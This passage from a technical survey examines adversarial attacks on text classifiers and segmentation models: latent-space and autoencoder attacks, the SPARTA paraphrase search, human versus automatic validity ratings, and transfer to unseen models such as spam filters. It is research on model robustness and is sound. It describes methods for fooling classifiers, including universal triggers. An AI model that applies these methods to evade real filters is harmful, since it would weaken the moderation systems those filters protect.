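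When rewriting existing reviews, the model fooled the victim on 87.1% from Rotten Tomatoes and 92.8% from IMDB. TextBugger, which misspells words or replaces them with synonyms, reached 85.1% and 90.5%. Ren and colleagues also tried the simplest way to decode a perturbed embedding, which is to take one FGSM step and replace each perturbed vector with the nearest word. This succeeded on 25.7% and 36.2%. The model was also the fastest of the three. After one to three hours of training, it took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger and 0.7 for FGSM.

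Ren and colleagues included two controls for reviews written from scratch. The first was the autoencoder before any adversarial training. The victim classifier misclassified 10.3% of its Rotten Tomatoes-style reviews and 20.1% of its IMDB-style ones, so this much apparent success comes from the decoder alone. For the second control, they left out the discriminators and had people read 100 texts from each model, counting a text as valid if it fooled the classifier and a reader still assigned it to the requested class.

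| Dataset | Discriminators | Victim's prediction differs from the requested class | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | no | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB | yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB | no | 94.3% | 12% |

Without discriminators, the success rate is slightly higher, but most of the successes are false. Ren and colleagues explain that the easiest way to get a review labelled positive classified as negative is to make it negative, for instance by adding "bad". The victim model then classifies the text correctly, but its answer still counts as an error. Even with discriminators, about a sixth of the apparent successes on Rotten Tomatoes were not valid.

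The language is also less natural than one might expect from an autoencoder. In one rewritten IMDB review, "read the novel" became "love the book", which is fluent, but "couldn't believe" became "was cared". More recent attacks use diffusion models, which start with a random vector and remove noise from it in many small steps. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes one such attack that combines a term for preserving meaning with a loss against a substitute classifier, much as Ren and colleagues combined their losses.

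### One gradient step on news stories

Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024), in *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, applied FGSM, the one-step image attack, directly to an autoencoder's vector. They believed this was the first white-box attack on a latent representation of text, although T3 had appeared in 2020. They attacked an LSTM classifier that sorted AG News stories into four topics with 90% accuracy.

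The encoder is a pretrained BERT that outputs 512 numbers, and the decoder is a two-layer LSTM. Sooksatra and colleagues trained both together with a small auxiliary classifier c, a single layer that predicts the topic from the encoder's vector. The joint loss is

R(x, D(E(x))) + λ · L(c(E(x)), y)

R is the reconstruction loss, the average cross-entropy over all tokens. The second term penalises the encoder if c cannot predict the topic y from the vector, and λ balances the two terms. The second term is meant to make the vector carry the meaning that the victim uses, but it rewards only information about the topic. Two stories about different sports can therefore have nearly the same vector without being penalised by this term, and only the reconstruction loss pushes them apart.

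The attack has four steps:

1. Encode the story as z = E(x).
2. Decode z without a perturbation to get the reconstruction D(z), and have the victim F classify it.
3. Compute z* = z + 0.05 · sign(∇L(F(D(z)), y)), with the gradient taken with respect to z.
4. Decode z* to get the adversarial story, x* = D(z*).

Each of the 512 numbers moves by 0.05, so the whole vector moves by 0.05 · √512, or about 1.13. Sooksatra and colleagues don't report how long the vectors are or how far apart different stories lie, so we can't tell whether this step is small. They also don't explain how the gradient passes through the decoder's choice of words. T3 and the method of Ren and colleagues needed smooth approximations for this.

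#### What happens without a perturbation

Sooksatra and colleagues print two news stories with their unperturbed reconstructions. The first story is about American cyclists winning three medals at the Athens Olympics, but in its reconstruction, India's cricket board praises Shane Warne around a test match against Australia. The second is about Burundi wanting sanctions on rebels after a massacre of Tutsi refugees, but its reconstruction is about Israeli troops killing two Palestinians in Gaza.

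Sooksatra and colleagues accept these results because the topic class is still right, sport in the first case and world news in the second. The joint loss would produce such results if the topic term had worked and the reconstruction term had largely failed. The decoder seems to have learned to write a typical story for a given region of the vector space. Its output may be fluent but is not a version of the input.

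In these experiments, an attack counts as successful if the victim gives the reconstruction D(z) the same class as the original story x and gives x* a different class. The first condition usefully excludes cases in which decoding alone changes the prediction. But both conditions depend only on the victim's predictions, and neither compares x* with x or checks what x* is about.

If the perturbation turns a business story into a genuine story about a new gadget, the victim is right to label it "Sci/Tech", but the attack still counts as a success. This could easily happen here because the auxiliary classifier has arranged the vectors by topic, and the gradient points in whatever direction makes the victim less likely to predict the original topic. A step in that direction may therefore produce a counterfactual, a text that really is about something else.

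#### The AG News results

The table gives the percentage of stories in each class for which the attack succeeded, broken down by the class the victim predicted afterwards. Each total is the sum of its row.

| Original class | To World | To Sport | To Business | To Sci/Tech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | – | 2.4% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
| Sport | 27.7% | – | 0% | 0.7% | 28.4% |
| Business | 9.8% | 0.7% | – | 14.9% | 25.4% |
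| Sci/Tech | 14.5% | 0.3% | 18.2% | – | 33.0% |

If the four classes are the same size, the attack succeeded on about a quarter of all stories. T-PGD's success rates on AG News were far higher, but this attack takes only one step and decodes one story, and the two attacks targeted different models.

Sooksatra and colleagues conclude that Sci/Tech stories are the most vulnerable and World stories the least. The pattern in the table could also arise if the decoder changed a story's topic to a neighbouring one, even if the victim classifier made no mistakes. Business and Sci/Tech overlap in AG News, where a report about a technology company could belong to either, and changes between these two classes are among the most common. The frequent change from Sport to World is harder to explain this way.

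The three printed attacks are similarly mixed. In one, the Houston Astros beat the Rockies to reach the baseball playoffs, and the victim model labels the story World, which is plainly wrong. Another reports a surge in Google's shares and a 39% rise in its profit, and the prediction changes from Business to Sci/Tech, which is understandable for a story about an internet company. The third combines government research funding with voting machines and is too garbled to have a clear topic; its prediction changes from Sci/Tech to World. Sooksatra and colleagues say that only a few words at the end of each story changed. If so, the perturbation damaged the text less than the decoder already had, but the final stories may still have little to do with the originals.

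They also didn't try random steps of the same length, which Yuan and colleagues did for T-PGD. With a decoder this inaccurate, a random step might change many of the predictions too.

### SPARTA: searching a better autoencoder

*The Semantic Bottleneck* (2026) is about reconstructing speech from brain recordings, where the vectors are also inexact. It names two properties that a vector space needs for decoding inexact vectors into text. A sentence should survive encoding and decoding, and vectors close to its own should decode to text with a similar meaning. The example in which cyclists became cricketers shows what happens without the first property.

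One autoencoder tested there is SONAR, a large multilingual model that its developers trained partly on translation. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) used SONAR for an attack without training it further. On a set of 790 short queries, SONAR's unperturbed reconstructions had a BLEU-4 score of 0.72 out of 1, while two other autoencoders scored 0.02 and 0.22. SONAR's vectors represent text length as well as meaning. One coordinate has a correlation of −0.96 with length, so a step along it presumably makes the sentence longer or shorter.

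SPARTA attacks segmentation models rather than text classifiers. These models receive an image and a query such as "What might the young girl be using to eat her dessert?" and mark the pixels that answer it. The attack searches for a paraphrase of the query that makes the marked region less accurate. It measures the damage by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

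#### The reinforcement-learning loop

SPARTA needs no gradients from the victim or the decoder. It keeps a normal distribution over SONAR vectors, with mean μ and a separate spread for each coordinate. At the start, μ is the encoding z₀ of the original query. The attack then repeats these steps 100 times:

1. Draw 32 vectors from the distribution and decode each one into a query.
2. Run the victim on the image with each query. The reward is −IoU, so a worse answer earns a higher reward.
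3. Shift the distribution towards vectors that earned more than expected and away from those that earned less.
4. Decode the new μ and save the result as a candidate paraphrase.

The third step uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that limits how much each update can gain from changing the probability of a sample. If a good vector becomes 1.5 times as likely as before, the objective uses a ratio of only 1.2. A penalty of 50,000 · ‖μ − z₀‖² keeps the search close to the original query. The penalty is 5 when μ is 0.01 away from z₀ and 20 when it is 0.02 away.

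The attacker needs the victim model's complete output and the correct region for every image, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. Decision-only attacks on classifiers use less information.

#### Results and the paraphrase filter

Zinkovich and colleagues tested six versions of three models (LISA, LISA++ and GSVA) on 300 samples from each of two datasets. The table gives the percentage of queries for which an attack found a valid paraphrase that lowered the IoU by at least 10%. It compares SPARTA with a single paraphrase by the language model Qwen3-32B and with PAIR, in which the same model revises its paraphrase based on the IoU.

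| Victim | LLMSeg-40k: one paraphrase | PAIR | SPARTA | ReasonSeg: one paraphrase | PAIR | SPARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA 7B | 25.1 | 22.5 | 42.4 | 24.9 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
| LISA-explanatory 7B | 21.0 | 25.5 | 42.5 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| LISA 13B | 18.8 | 21.0 | 38.4 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| LISA-explanatory 13B | 18.5 | 21.8 | 40.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 32.8 |
| LISA++ 7B | 19.7 | 14.0 | 23.9 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 23.1 |
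| GSVA 13B | 23.1 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 37.0 |

SPARTA ranked first in eleven of the twelve cases. Zinkovich and colleagues adapted GBDA to these models with full access to the models' gradients, but it never exceeded 14.4% because few of its token replacements were valid paraphrases.

These percentages are not comparable with success rates against classifiers, where an attack succeeds only if the prediction changes. Here a drop in IoU from 0.80 to 0.72 counts as a success, even though the model might still mark the right object.

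The methods also differ in how many attempts they get. SPARTA runs the victim on 3,200 sampled queries per image and ends with up to 100 candidates to choose from. PAIR gets ten revisions, and the simple baseline gets one attempt. The baseline still succeeds on 21% of the LLMSeg-40k queries on average, compared with 39% for SPARTA. Zinkovich and colleagues don't report a run that draws the same number of vectors around z₀ without learning from the rewards, so it is unclear how much the reinforcement learning contributes.

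A paraphrase counts as valid if it passes an automatic filter. Qwen3-32B must score it five out of five, its capitalisation and final punctuation must match the original's, and the two texts' vectors in another embedding model must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.825. Zinkovich and colleagues checked the filter against 310 pairs they labelled by hand. The filter accepted 85% of the valid paraphrases, but only 67% of those it accepted were valid.

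The pairs came from several attacks, so the error rate for SPARTA alone is unknown. The rate could well be higher among the final results, because the evaluation picks the candidate that lowers the IoU most out of all those that pass the filter. A query that now describes a different object is especially likely to lower it.

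## Human judgments and automatic scores of meaning and label

A classifier can't determine whether an altered sentence still deserves its old label, and the automatic filter in the SPARTA experiments accepted many false paraphrases. The remaining option is to ask people. But researchers have asked raters quite different questions, so a good rating in one study may be weak evidence about what another study measured.

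### Four properties that can come apart

Altering a sentence can change its meaning, its correct label or its fluency, and readers may not notice the alteration. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) warn in *Elephant in the Room* that changing a single word can change a text's meaning, readability and label. These don't have to change together, as four pairs of sentences show.

| Original | Altered | Same meaning | Same label | Fluent | Hard to notice |
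|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plot is never dull | The plot is often dull | no | no | yes | yes |
| Nortel expects revenue to fall short | Nortel expects income to fall short | no | yes | yes | yes |
| This idea is far less funny than the original | This idea is far smaller funny than the original | roughly | yes | no | no |
| I loved every minute | There wasn't a minute I didn't love | yes | yes | yes | only without the original |

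The first and last pairs are invented. The second simplifies a T-PGD attack that fooled XLNet on a news story. Revenue and income differ, but the story is about business whichever word it uses. The third is a shortened film review from the AdvGLUE benchmark described below.

Whether a reader notices a change depends on what they see. Someone who reads only "The plot is often dull" has no reason to suspect an edit. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes attacks that aim to look like the original (visual imperceptibility) from those that aim to mean the same (semantic imperceptibility). The one-word edit in the first row does well by the visual standard but fails the semantic one because it reverses the meaning.

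Only one of the four properties, the label, is part of the definition of an adversarial example. The others matter only for some uses.

### What the automatic scores measure

*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) justifies using proxy measures on the grounds that collecting human ratings for every altered sentence is slow and expensive. Yuan and colleagues used three proxy measures for T-PGD: similarity, perplexity and grammar errors.

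The similarity score compares the two sentences' USE vectors, u and v, usually through the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Two sentences with the same topic and most of the same words tend to score high, even if one reverses the other's meaning. The score also isn't a percentage, so 0.92 doesn't mean that 92% of the meaning was preserved.

People judge whether meaning is preserved more strictly than the usual similarity thresholds do. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked readers to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that a change had preserved the meaning. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' proposed minimum of 4. They concluded that attacks would need much higher similarity thresholds, for both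 swapped words and whole sentences, to preserve meaning.

The formula for the perplexity of a text of N tokens is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The score can't detect a reversed meaning, because "often dull" is about as ordinary as "never dull". It also punishes unusual words, especially in short texts. If one token's probability drops from 1/10 to 1/100,000 and nothing else changes, the perplexity of a 10-token sentence rises by a factor of 2.5, but that of a 40-token sentence by only 1.26.

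An attack can score well on perplexity and still produce a very different sentence. Against XLNet on SST-2, GBDA raised perplexity by only 28, compared with 335 for T-PGD, but it also changed 45% of the words. GBDA's loss includes a language-model term, so it partly optimises for perplexity. A few extreme sentences can also distort an average. This could explain why BERT-Attack on MNLI raised perplexity by 10,957 for XLNet but by between 456 and 604 for three other victims.

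Yuan and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, which looks for violations of a fixed set of rules. It also finds no error in "The plot is often dull", and it misses many of the errors that readers report. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text*, surveyed 378 people about sentences from nine word-replacement attacks. Readers who could compare the original and adversarial versions reported new grammar errors in 40.6% of the adversarial texts, while LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

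Some of their other findings about grammar are strange. When readers saw each text alone, BERT-Attack appeared to have the fewest errors of the nine attacks and CLARE, another attack based on a masked language model, the most. When they also saw the original, the order was reversed. Readers also seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, and to trust ungrammatical texts more than grammatical ones. The questionnaire asked whether the text "respects grammar rules", so all of these results would make sense if Dyrmishi and colleagues had counted "yes" as a report of errors. This is only a guess, but if it is right, grammar errors do make readers suspicious, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

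All three scores become less reliable when an attack uses them to choose sentences, as T-PGD does with similarity. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* therefore treats the scoring models as possible targets of attack too.

### Three judges and 300 sentences

Yuan and colleagues mixed 100 original SST-2 sentences with 100 from T-PGD and 100 from BERT-Attack. Three judges, who did not know where each sentence came from, labelled all 300 and rated grammar and fluency together from 1 to 5.

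| Source | Judges' label matches the original label | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 92% | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 68% | 3.52 |
| BERT-Attack | 48% | 3.41 |

T-PGD preserves labels better than BERT-Attack. The gap is 20 percentage points, about three times its standard error with 100 sentences from each attack. The difference in fluency is small, and both attacks made the text clearly worse.

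The similarity scores were much more favorable than the human judgments. Against BERT on SST-2, T-PGD averaged 0.92 and BERT-Attack averaged 0.81. The scores put the two attacks in the right order, but one could not have predicted from BERT-Attack's 0.81 that the judges would match the original label less than half the time.

SST-2 has only two classes, so a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. BERT-Attack's 48% could therefore mean either that it reversed the sentiment of about half the reviews or that many reviews had become so garbled that the judges were guessing. The judges had to choose a label, and the reported averages don't separate these cases.

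Yuan and colleagues don't report how they recruited the judges or what instructions they gave them, and they ran no human test on MNLI or AG News. A test on AG News would have been useful, because T-PGD's similarity score against BERT there was only 0.75.

### How much of the 97% is left

T-PGD fooled BERT on 97.00% of the SST-2 sentences. If people would still give the original label to 68% of the successful sentences, the share of attacks that succeed with the label intact is

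0.97 × 0.68 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. For BERT-Attack, the same calculation turns 90.36% into 43%, so T-PGD's lead grows from 7 percentage points to about 23.

The calculation assumes that the 100 judged sentences are a random sample of successful attacks on BERT. Yuan and colleagues don't name the victim model in the human test, but T-PGD's success rates against the other three victims were also above 93%. They also don't say whether the sample contained failed attacks. If it did, the share would have to lie between 65% and 68%, so this matters much less than the small sample size. The sample size gives the 68% a margin of about nine percentage points in either direction, and the result could easily be anything from 57% to 75%.

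A harder problem is how to interpret the judges' mistakes. They also disagreed with the original label on 8% of the unaltered sentences. Let p be the true share of T-PGD sentences that keep their label, and suppose first that all the others have clearly reversed their sentiment. If judges misread 8% of the sentences of either kind, then

0.92p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.68

which gives p = 0.71. Now suppose instead that the other sentences are unclear and the judges guess:

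0.92p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.68

This gives p = 0.43.

| Interpretation of the 68% | Sentences that keep a clear label | Attacks that succeed with the label intact |
|---|---|---|
| Taken at face value | 68% | 66% |
| The rest have reversed labels | 71% | 69% |
| The rest are unclear and judges guess | 43% | 42% |

T-PGD's printed examples include "the movie bounce & all over & map", which many readers would find hard to label. The 66% is a reasonable headline figure, but a substantial number of those sentences may therefore have matched by luck.

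### Ratings of the autoencoder attacks

Zhao and colleagues, whose method searches around a sentence's vector for the nearest point that changes the classifier's prediction, did not ask readers about the label. In what they called a pilot study, they took 20 premise-hypothesis pairs, generated an altered hypothesis for each pair against each of two classifiers, and collected four responses to each question.

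| What readers rated | Attack on the LSTM | Attack on the TreeLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the altered hypothesis | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Closeness to the unaltered hypothesis | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The more accurate classifier, the TreeLSTM, needed larger changes, and readers noticed them. But their answers don't establish whether an attack is valid, because that depends on whether the original label still holds, not on how similar the sentences are. In one example, the premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", and the original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Against the TreeLSTM, the search returned "A man is winning a race". Few people would call this similar to the original, but it still contradicts the premise, so the classifier's new answer, neutral, is an error.

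The exact scores are also uncertain because they come from only 20 pairs. Even if all 80 responses to a question were independent, the score of 0.58 would have a standard error of more than five percentage points.

T3, which adds an altered sentence to a review, had much larger tests. To compare its two variants, Wang and colleagues showed 28 crowd workers 600 pairs of adversarial texts and asked which text in each pair was better. At least five workers judged each pair. The majority preferred the sentence-level variant to the word-level one by 65.67% to 34.33% of pairs for sentiment and 69.50% to 30.50% for question answering. Because workers only compared the variants with each other, both could still read badly.

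Another 505 workers did the classifiers' tasks on 100 original and 100 adversarial texts per task. Their majority vote on sentiment was correct for 95% of the original reviews and 82% of the adversarial ones from each variant. On questions about a passage, people scored 90.99 with the original texts, 81.78 with the sentence-level variant and 82.90 with the word-level variant.

Wang and colleagues describe human performance as "barely affected" and put the drop at about 10% for both tasks. For sentiment the drop is 13 percentage points, close to the 14% drop that they cite as the worse result of an older attack. They argue that part of the loss in question answering comes from breaking ties between workers' answers at random. If ties always went to the answer closest to the truth, the word-level score would rise from 82.90 to 89.17. But they don't report the score for the original passages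 under the same rule, which a fair comparison would need.

Readers may have made some mistakes because the adversarial paragraphs were longer, by about 12 tokens on average. An attack that adds a sentence can also be expected to confuse some readers, because it puts praise and criticism side by side. The same multiplication as before reduces word-level T3's targeted success against BERT from 99.0% to about 81% with the label intact, and the sentence-level variant's from 46.6% to about 38%. This again assumes that the rated texts are typical of the successful ones.

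T3 seems to preserve labels better than T-PGD, but the tests differ too much to rank the two attacks. T3 leaves the original review in place, Yelp reviews are longer than SST-2 sentences, and a majority vote hides individual mistakes that an average over three judges includes. There are no human ratings for the news-story attack of Sooksatra and colleagues, in which cyclists became cricketers before any perturbation.

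### Nine attacks under the same conditions

Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided many of these differences by testing nine attacks in one survey. They attacked DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film and service reviews of up to 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and never two versions of the same text. They chose a sentiment for each text and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw some altered texts next to their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved.

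| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| All nine | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

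Participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of unaltered texts and suspected alteration in 21.4% of them. They mislabeled 28% of the adversarial texts, but because they also mislabeled some unaltered texts, only about 17 percentage points of that can be due to the attacks.

BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack, the three attacks that take their words from a masked language model, all rank in the lower half for preserving labels. Such a model picks words that fit the context, and these can include opposites. T-PGD's decoder has the same weakness, although its reconstruction loss and antonym filter counteract it. The four best attacks didn't differ significantly from unaltered text, so an attack can fool a classifier and still preserve the label.

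TextFooler's label match is close to that of unaltered text, but readers found most of its sentences suspicious. Both this survey and the one by Morris and colleagues found that it often changes the meaning. Changing more words made a text more suspicious and less clear, but had no measurable effect on whether readers gave it the correct label. The share of changed words, which T-PGD keeps low, is therefore a poor guide to whether a text keeps its label.

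BERT-Attack's label match is 71% here but 48% in the test by Yuan and colleagues, which used different texts, attack settings and readers. T-PGD's 68% therefore shouldn't be compared with the 71% in this table. T-PGD clearly beat BERT-Attack when the same judges rated both.

Results from other human tests also vary with the kind of text. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), people's accuracy on 100 altered IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. These reviews are long, so plenty of evidence of the writer's opinion remains after a few words are replaced. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), volunteers gave 200 altered AG News stories an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1, but the volunteers' labels matched the correct ones for only 77% of the stories. Some of the mismatches may occur because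 AG News's business and technology categories overlap.

More recent work, from 2025, has looked mainly at whether altered texts make readers suspicious. Researchers have collected new ratings of how odd these texts seem, and have tried to prevent the oddest ones by restricting changes to names, word endings and the use of foreign words. These restrictions could make attacks harder to spot without making the altered texts any more likely to keep their original label.

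### The 90% that AdvGLUE threw away

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built the AdvGLUE benchmark from 14 kinds of adversarial text, including T3. They report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the human annotators, but their own breakdown does not support that description of the 90%.

To be kept, each example had to fool two further models, and a word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. Five trained annotators then labelled it, and at least four had to choose the original label. The average losses for the five word-level attacks on SST-2 were as follows.

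| Reason for rejection | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5% |
| Changed too many words | 16.0% |
| Too little agreement among annotators | 8.1% |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

Human judgment accounts for only 12 of the nearly 90 percentage points. A sentence that fools one model but not another may still be a valid adversarial example.

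Only about 22% of the SST-2 examples reached the annotators, who rejected just over half of them. On the other four tasks, the annotators rejected between 58% and 71% of the examples they saw.

Unaltered sentences would not all have passed this test either. In a trial on ordinary SST-2 sentences, the qualified annotators were individually right 89.2% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, at least four out of five would agree on the correct label for

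0.892⁵ + 5 × 0.892⁴ × 0.108 ≈ 0.91

or 91% of the sentences. A rejection rate of 9% for ordinary text is far below 53%. On MNLI, where individual accuracy was 80.4%, the same calculation gives 25%, compared with 71% for adversarial text. The attacks therefore did make labels much less certain, even among examples with few changed words.

T3 appears here in a more demanding form than in its own study. The printed example alters a sentence in place, changing "has" to "had" in "Jobs has never really let this idea go". On SST-2, T3 fooled the models on 97.69% of the sentences, but only 10.45% remained after all the filters. The published breakdown by stage covers only word-level attacks, so one can't tell how many of T3's sentences the annotators rejected. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.23 before filtering to 0.44 afterwards. Among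 the surviving sentences, a randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on only 78%, compared with 85% to 91% for the word-level attacks.

### If the aim is only to cause errors

An attacker who only wants a classifier to fail often has no reason to care whether the text is fluent or the changes are noticeable. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible*, argue that security research should start from what real attackers want, and they propose simple rule-based attacks for this purpose. A spammer, for example, can accept odd spelling if the message gets through and people still understand the offer.

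But the spammer does need the message to remain spam. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point about hate speech, which achieves nothing for its author if readers no longer find it hateful. They, too, think the right criteria depend on the attacker's situation. A text can lose its elegance, and even much of its original meaning, and still keep its label.

A simpler objection to setting the correct label aside is that a classifier's errors can't be counted without it. If 32% of T-PGD's sentences had truly reversed their sentiment, the usual success rate would be 32% even against a classifier that made no errors.

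The reply is stronger when the attacker wants a particular output, whether or not it is justified. A restaurant owner who adds a sentence to a bad review and gets a five-star prediction has succeeded, even if the mixed text no longer deserves one star. This is a weakness in a rating system that lets owners edit reviews, but it isn't evidence that the classifier misclassified the text.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, allows invalid words and syntax errors only when the attack is meant to improve the model, and still requires the correct output to stay the same for tasks such as sentiment analysis. If a sentence is too garbled for readers to label, there is no correct answer to judge the classifier against. One could reasonably test whether the classifier's confidence drops on such text, but an attack success rate doesn't measure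 that.

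## Transfer experiments: whether the decoded sentences fool other models

Someone who wants to get past a company's spam filter usually can't compute gradients through it. They can attack a classifier of their own instead and hope that the finished sentences also fool the filter. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, give the usual measure of how often this works:

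fooling rate = Q / P

P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the source model, which the attacker used to create them. Q is the number of those examples that also fool the victim model. In research on text, "transfer" can mean fooling both models in this way or something rather different.

### Static transfer, queries and different training data

In a static transfer test, the attacker finalizes each sentence using only the source model, and the victim model then classifies it once.

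In most of their transfer tests, T-PGD and GBDA take gradients from a proxy model but send candidates to the victim model until one fools it, so the victim's outputs help choose the sentence. If each candidate has an independent 10% chance of working, a static test with one candidate per sentence gives a success rate of 10%, while allowing 20 tries per sentence gives 88%.

In a third design, the proxy is trained on different data from the victim, because an outsider rarely has the victim's training data. Such a proxy can be used in a static test or in an attack that queries the victim, and the two would again give very different success rates.

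Even two static tests may measure different things. Some studies report the victim's accuracy after the attack, which also reflects inputs it had already misclassified. Others leave unclear whether the total includes sentences that failed to fool the source model.

### T-PGD from BERT to RoBERTa

Yuan and colleagues ran one static test. They attacked BERT with five methods on 1,000 sentences from SST-2, then tested the resulting sentences on RoBERTa. The last column of the table comes from their main experiment, in which each attack could query RoBERTa.

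| Attack | Success on BERT | Same sentences on RoBERTa | Attack with queries to RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 97.00% | 45.29% | 94.75% |
| PSO | 85.60% | 44.73% | 85.50% |
| PWWS | 75.12% | 28.21% | 77.03% |
| TextFooler | 85.36% | 18.00% | 87.28% |
| BERT-Attack | 90.36% | 11.02% | 93.53% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that T-PGD's sentences transfer best, but its lead over PSO is about half a percentage point, and each rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The order might reverse under the definition of Gu and colleagues. The fooling rate would then be about 52% for PSO and 47% for T-PGD, if the 1,000 sentences include those that failed on BERT and none of these fooled RoBERTa. PSO only swaps words for others with related meanings, so sentences can transfer this well without being decoded from hidden states.

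RoBERTa also gets 5.8% of ordinary SST-2 sentences wrong. Unless the researchers removed these first, about half of BERT-Attack's 11% could be errors RoBERTa would have made without the attack.

The gap between 45.29% and 94.75% shows how much queries matter. When T-PGD could query RoBERTa, it fooled the model on 56.59% of the sentences even with random noise in place of the gradient. Trying many candidates in random directions therefore worked better than sending RoBERTa one finished sentence from the full attack on BERT.

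### Proxies trained on other reviews

Yuan and colleagues also tried proxies trained on different data from the victim, a BERT classifier trained on SST-2. T-PGD succeeded on 97.00% of the sentences with a proxy trained on the same data as the victim, 96.40% with one trained on Amazon reviews, and 93.30% with one trained on IMDB. Similarity hardly changed either, at 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 respectively.

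An attacker with query access apparently doesn't need the victim's training data, at least if other data for the same task are available. The experiment can't show how well finished sentences would transfer to other models, because T-PGD queried the victim throughout. The proxy and the victim also started from pretrained BERT models, so they differed only in their fine-tuning data.

### Triggers and added sentences

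Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, ran static tests across architectures and across datasets. Their attack looks for a trigger, one short phrase that causes errors when placed in front of any review. A generator and an autoencoder's decoder turn a vector of random numbers into words, much as in Zhao and colleagues' method. Projected gradient descent adjusts the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point.

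The trigger "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" reduced an LSTM's accuracy on negative SST reviews from 82.57% to 8.55%. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the attacked models lost when the triggers came from another model.

| Source | Victim | Loss on positive reviews | Loss on negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | 13.91 | 51.19 |
| BERT, SST | LSTM, SST | 41.26 | 25.33 |
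| LSTM, SST | LSTM, IMDB | 28.85 | 18.13 |
| LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, SST | 33.67 | 30.05 |

The triggers clearly transfer, but the exact figures are unreliable. The same trigger is used for every review, so each figure depends on very few phrases, however many reviews the test set contains. Song and colleagues banned a list of sentiment words from the triggers to keep them from simply changing the review's sentiment. That is a partial safeguard, because a phrase like "deeply affected" still has an emotional tone. Their human raters judged only whether the text seemed natural, not whether its sentiment had changed.

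T3, which adds an altered copy of one of a review's sentences to the start of the review, also transfers about half the time. Wang and colleagues generated adversarial reviews against BERT and tested them on SAM, the older recurrent network, and vice versa. The table gives the share of reviews that reached the target class, which was five stars for bad reviews and one star for good ones. TextFooler could query the victim model but edit only the added sentence.

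| Victim | Source | T3, attacking the victim directly | T3, static | Seq2Sick, static | TextFooler, with queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SAM | 99.0% | 49.9% | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| SAM | BERT | 95.6% | 51.6% | 33.3% | 11.3% |

These are all results for the word-level variant. The untargeted rates, 68.6% and 66.9%, again include the reviews that each victim already got wrong.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on question answering, where T3 adds a sentence to the end of a passage. The figures are F1 scores against the correct answers, so a lower score means a more damaging attack.

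| Victim | No attack | Direct attack | Source with the same architecture | Source with the other architecture | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.6 | 33.2 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 52.6 |
| BiDAF | 70.6 | 17.6 | 22.5 | 34.5 | 32.0 |

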